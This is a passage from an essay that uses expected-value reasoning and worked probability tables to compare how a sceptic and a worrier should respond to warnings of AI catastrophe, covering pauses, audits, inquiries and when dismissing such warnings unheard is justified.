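| Chance that a pause causes an equal disaster | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| **Threshold for a pause** | **11%** | **5%** |
| Dismiss unheard? | No | No |
| Look into it? | Yes, if the inquiry is a good one | Yes |
| Act? | Audits, narrowly, but no pause | Audits and a pause |

The sceptic is right to oppose a pause. On these figures, even a free pause would increase the total risk, because it would avert half of a 0.8% risk, or 0.4 percentage points, while adding a risk of 0.5%. But the sceptic should support some cheaper measures. If compulsory outside audits cost 100 and averted a fifth of the expected loss, they would be worthwhile above a probability of 0.5%. The margin is thin. If audits averted only a tenth of the loss, the threshold would be 1%, which is above the 0.8%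 risk, and he should oppose them.

The sceptic also gains from a good inquiry. If it detected half of real dangers and wrongly flagged 1% of imaginary ones, it would save him 116, or about 2% of the cost of a pause, before subtracting the cost of the inquiry. If it wrongly flagged 5% instead, he would lose about 100 because it would lead to too many needless pauses. He is therefore right to ask for strong evidence and not to be swayed by alarming anecdotes.

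The worrier also has reason to examine the evidence, although she is already willing to act. Evidence about five times as probable in a safe world as in a dangerous one would lower her estimate of the risk below the threshold at which she would act. A pause would also not be worthwhile to her if it averted less than about 12% of the expected loss, for instance because rival countries ignored it.

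### Which inputs drive the difference

To find out why the two disagree, we can give the sceptic the worrier's inputs one at a time.

| Change to the sceptic's inputs | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Cues as strong as the worrier thinks | 1.4% |
| A 50% chance that the old record no longer applies | 0.9% |
| A 20% chance of catastrophe if it no longer applies | 2.7% |
| Both of the worrier's views on novelty | 10.4% |
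| The worrier's class | 10.9% |

The choice of class matters most. The worrier's is weak because much of her 8.3% comes from the starting assumption in Laplace's rule. If she started instead from the 1% used earlier, ten failures would lower her estimate to about 0.9%. The sceptic's class is flawed because most of his 200 claims had no evidence behind them, while warnings of AI catastrophe do.

Their views on novelty matter nearly as much, but only in combination with their views on danger. Convincing the sceptic that AI is new would barely change his estimate unless he also came to believe that it is dangerous, and he can judge the danger only from evidence about AI. The costs don't affect the verdicts, because each of them would reach the same decision about a pause with the other's threshold.

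Real disputes look similar. Koçak and colleagues compare two guests of the Lex Fridman podcast, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They differ over how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, as they have in the past, while Yampolskiy thinks people would get no second chance after the first serious failure. Counting more old prophecies won't settle these disagreements, but measuring the pace of research and testing whether people can control AI systems might.

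### What someone must believe to dismiss them unheard

A perfect inquiry that cost 10 would be worth making for the sceptic unless the probability of catastrophe was below about 1 in 4,450. The record of failed claims can't justify a probability that low, since 200 failures give 1 in 202. Even if the record implied no danger at all, a 10% chance that it no longer applies, combined with a 1% chance of catastrophe in that case, would still give a probability of 1 in 1,000.

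Someone who wants to assign a lower probability needs a separate reason to be confident about AI, such as that machines can't surpass human researchers or that people will always be able to switch them off. Either reason would justify dismissal if it were certain enough. But a person can't become that certain without considering the evidence against it, including METR's findings and the views of specialists who disagree, and that means evaluating the warning itself rather than dismissing it as part of a class.

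The other way to justify dismissal is to believe that no result of an inquiry would change what anyone does. A legislator might believe this if every possible precaution were useless or more dangerous than AI itself, but that would have to be true of audits as well as a pause. The belief comes much more naturally to a private reader who has no influence over AI companies and no training to judge the research, and who can reasonably leave the inquiry to others.
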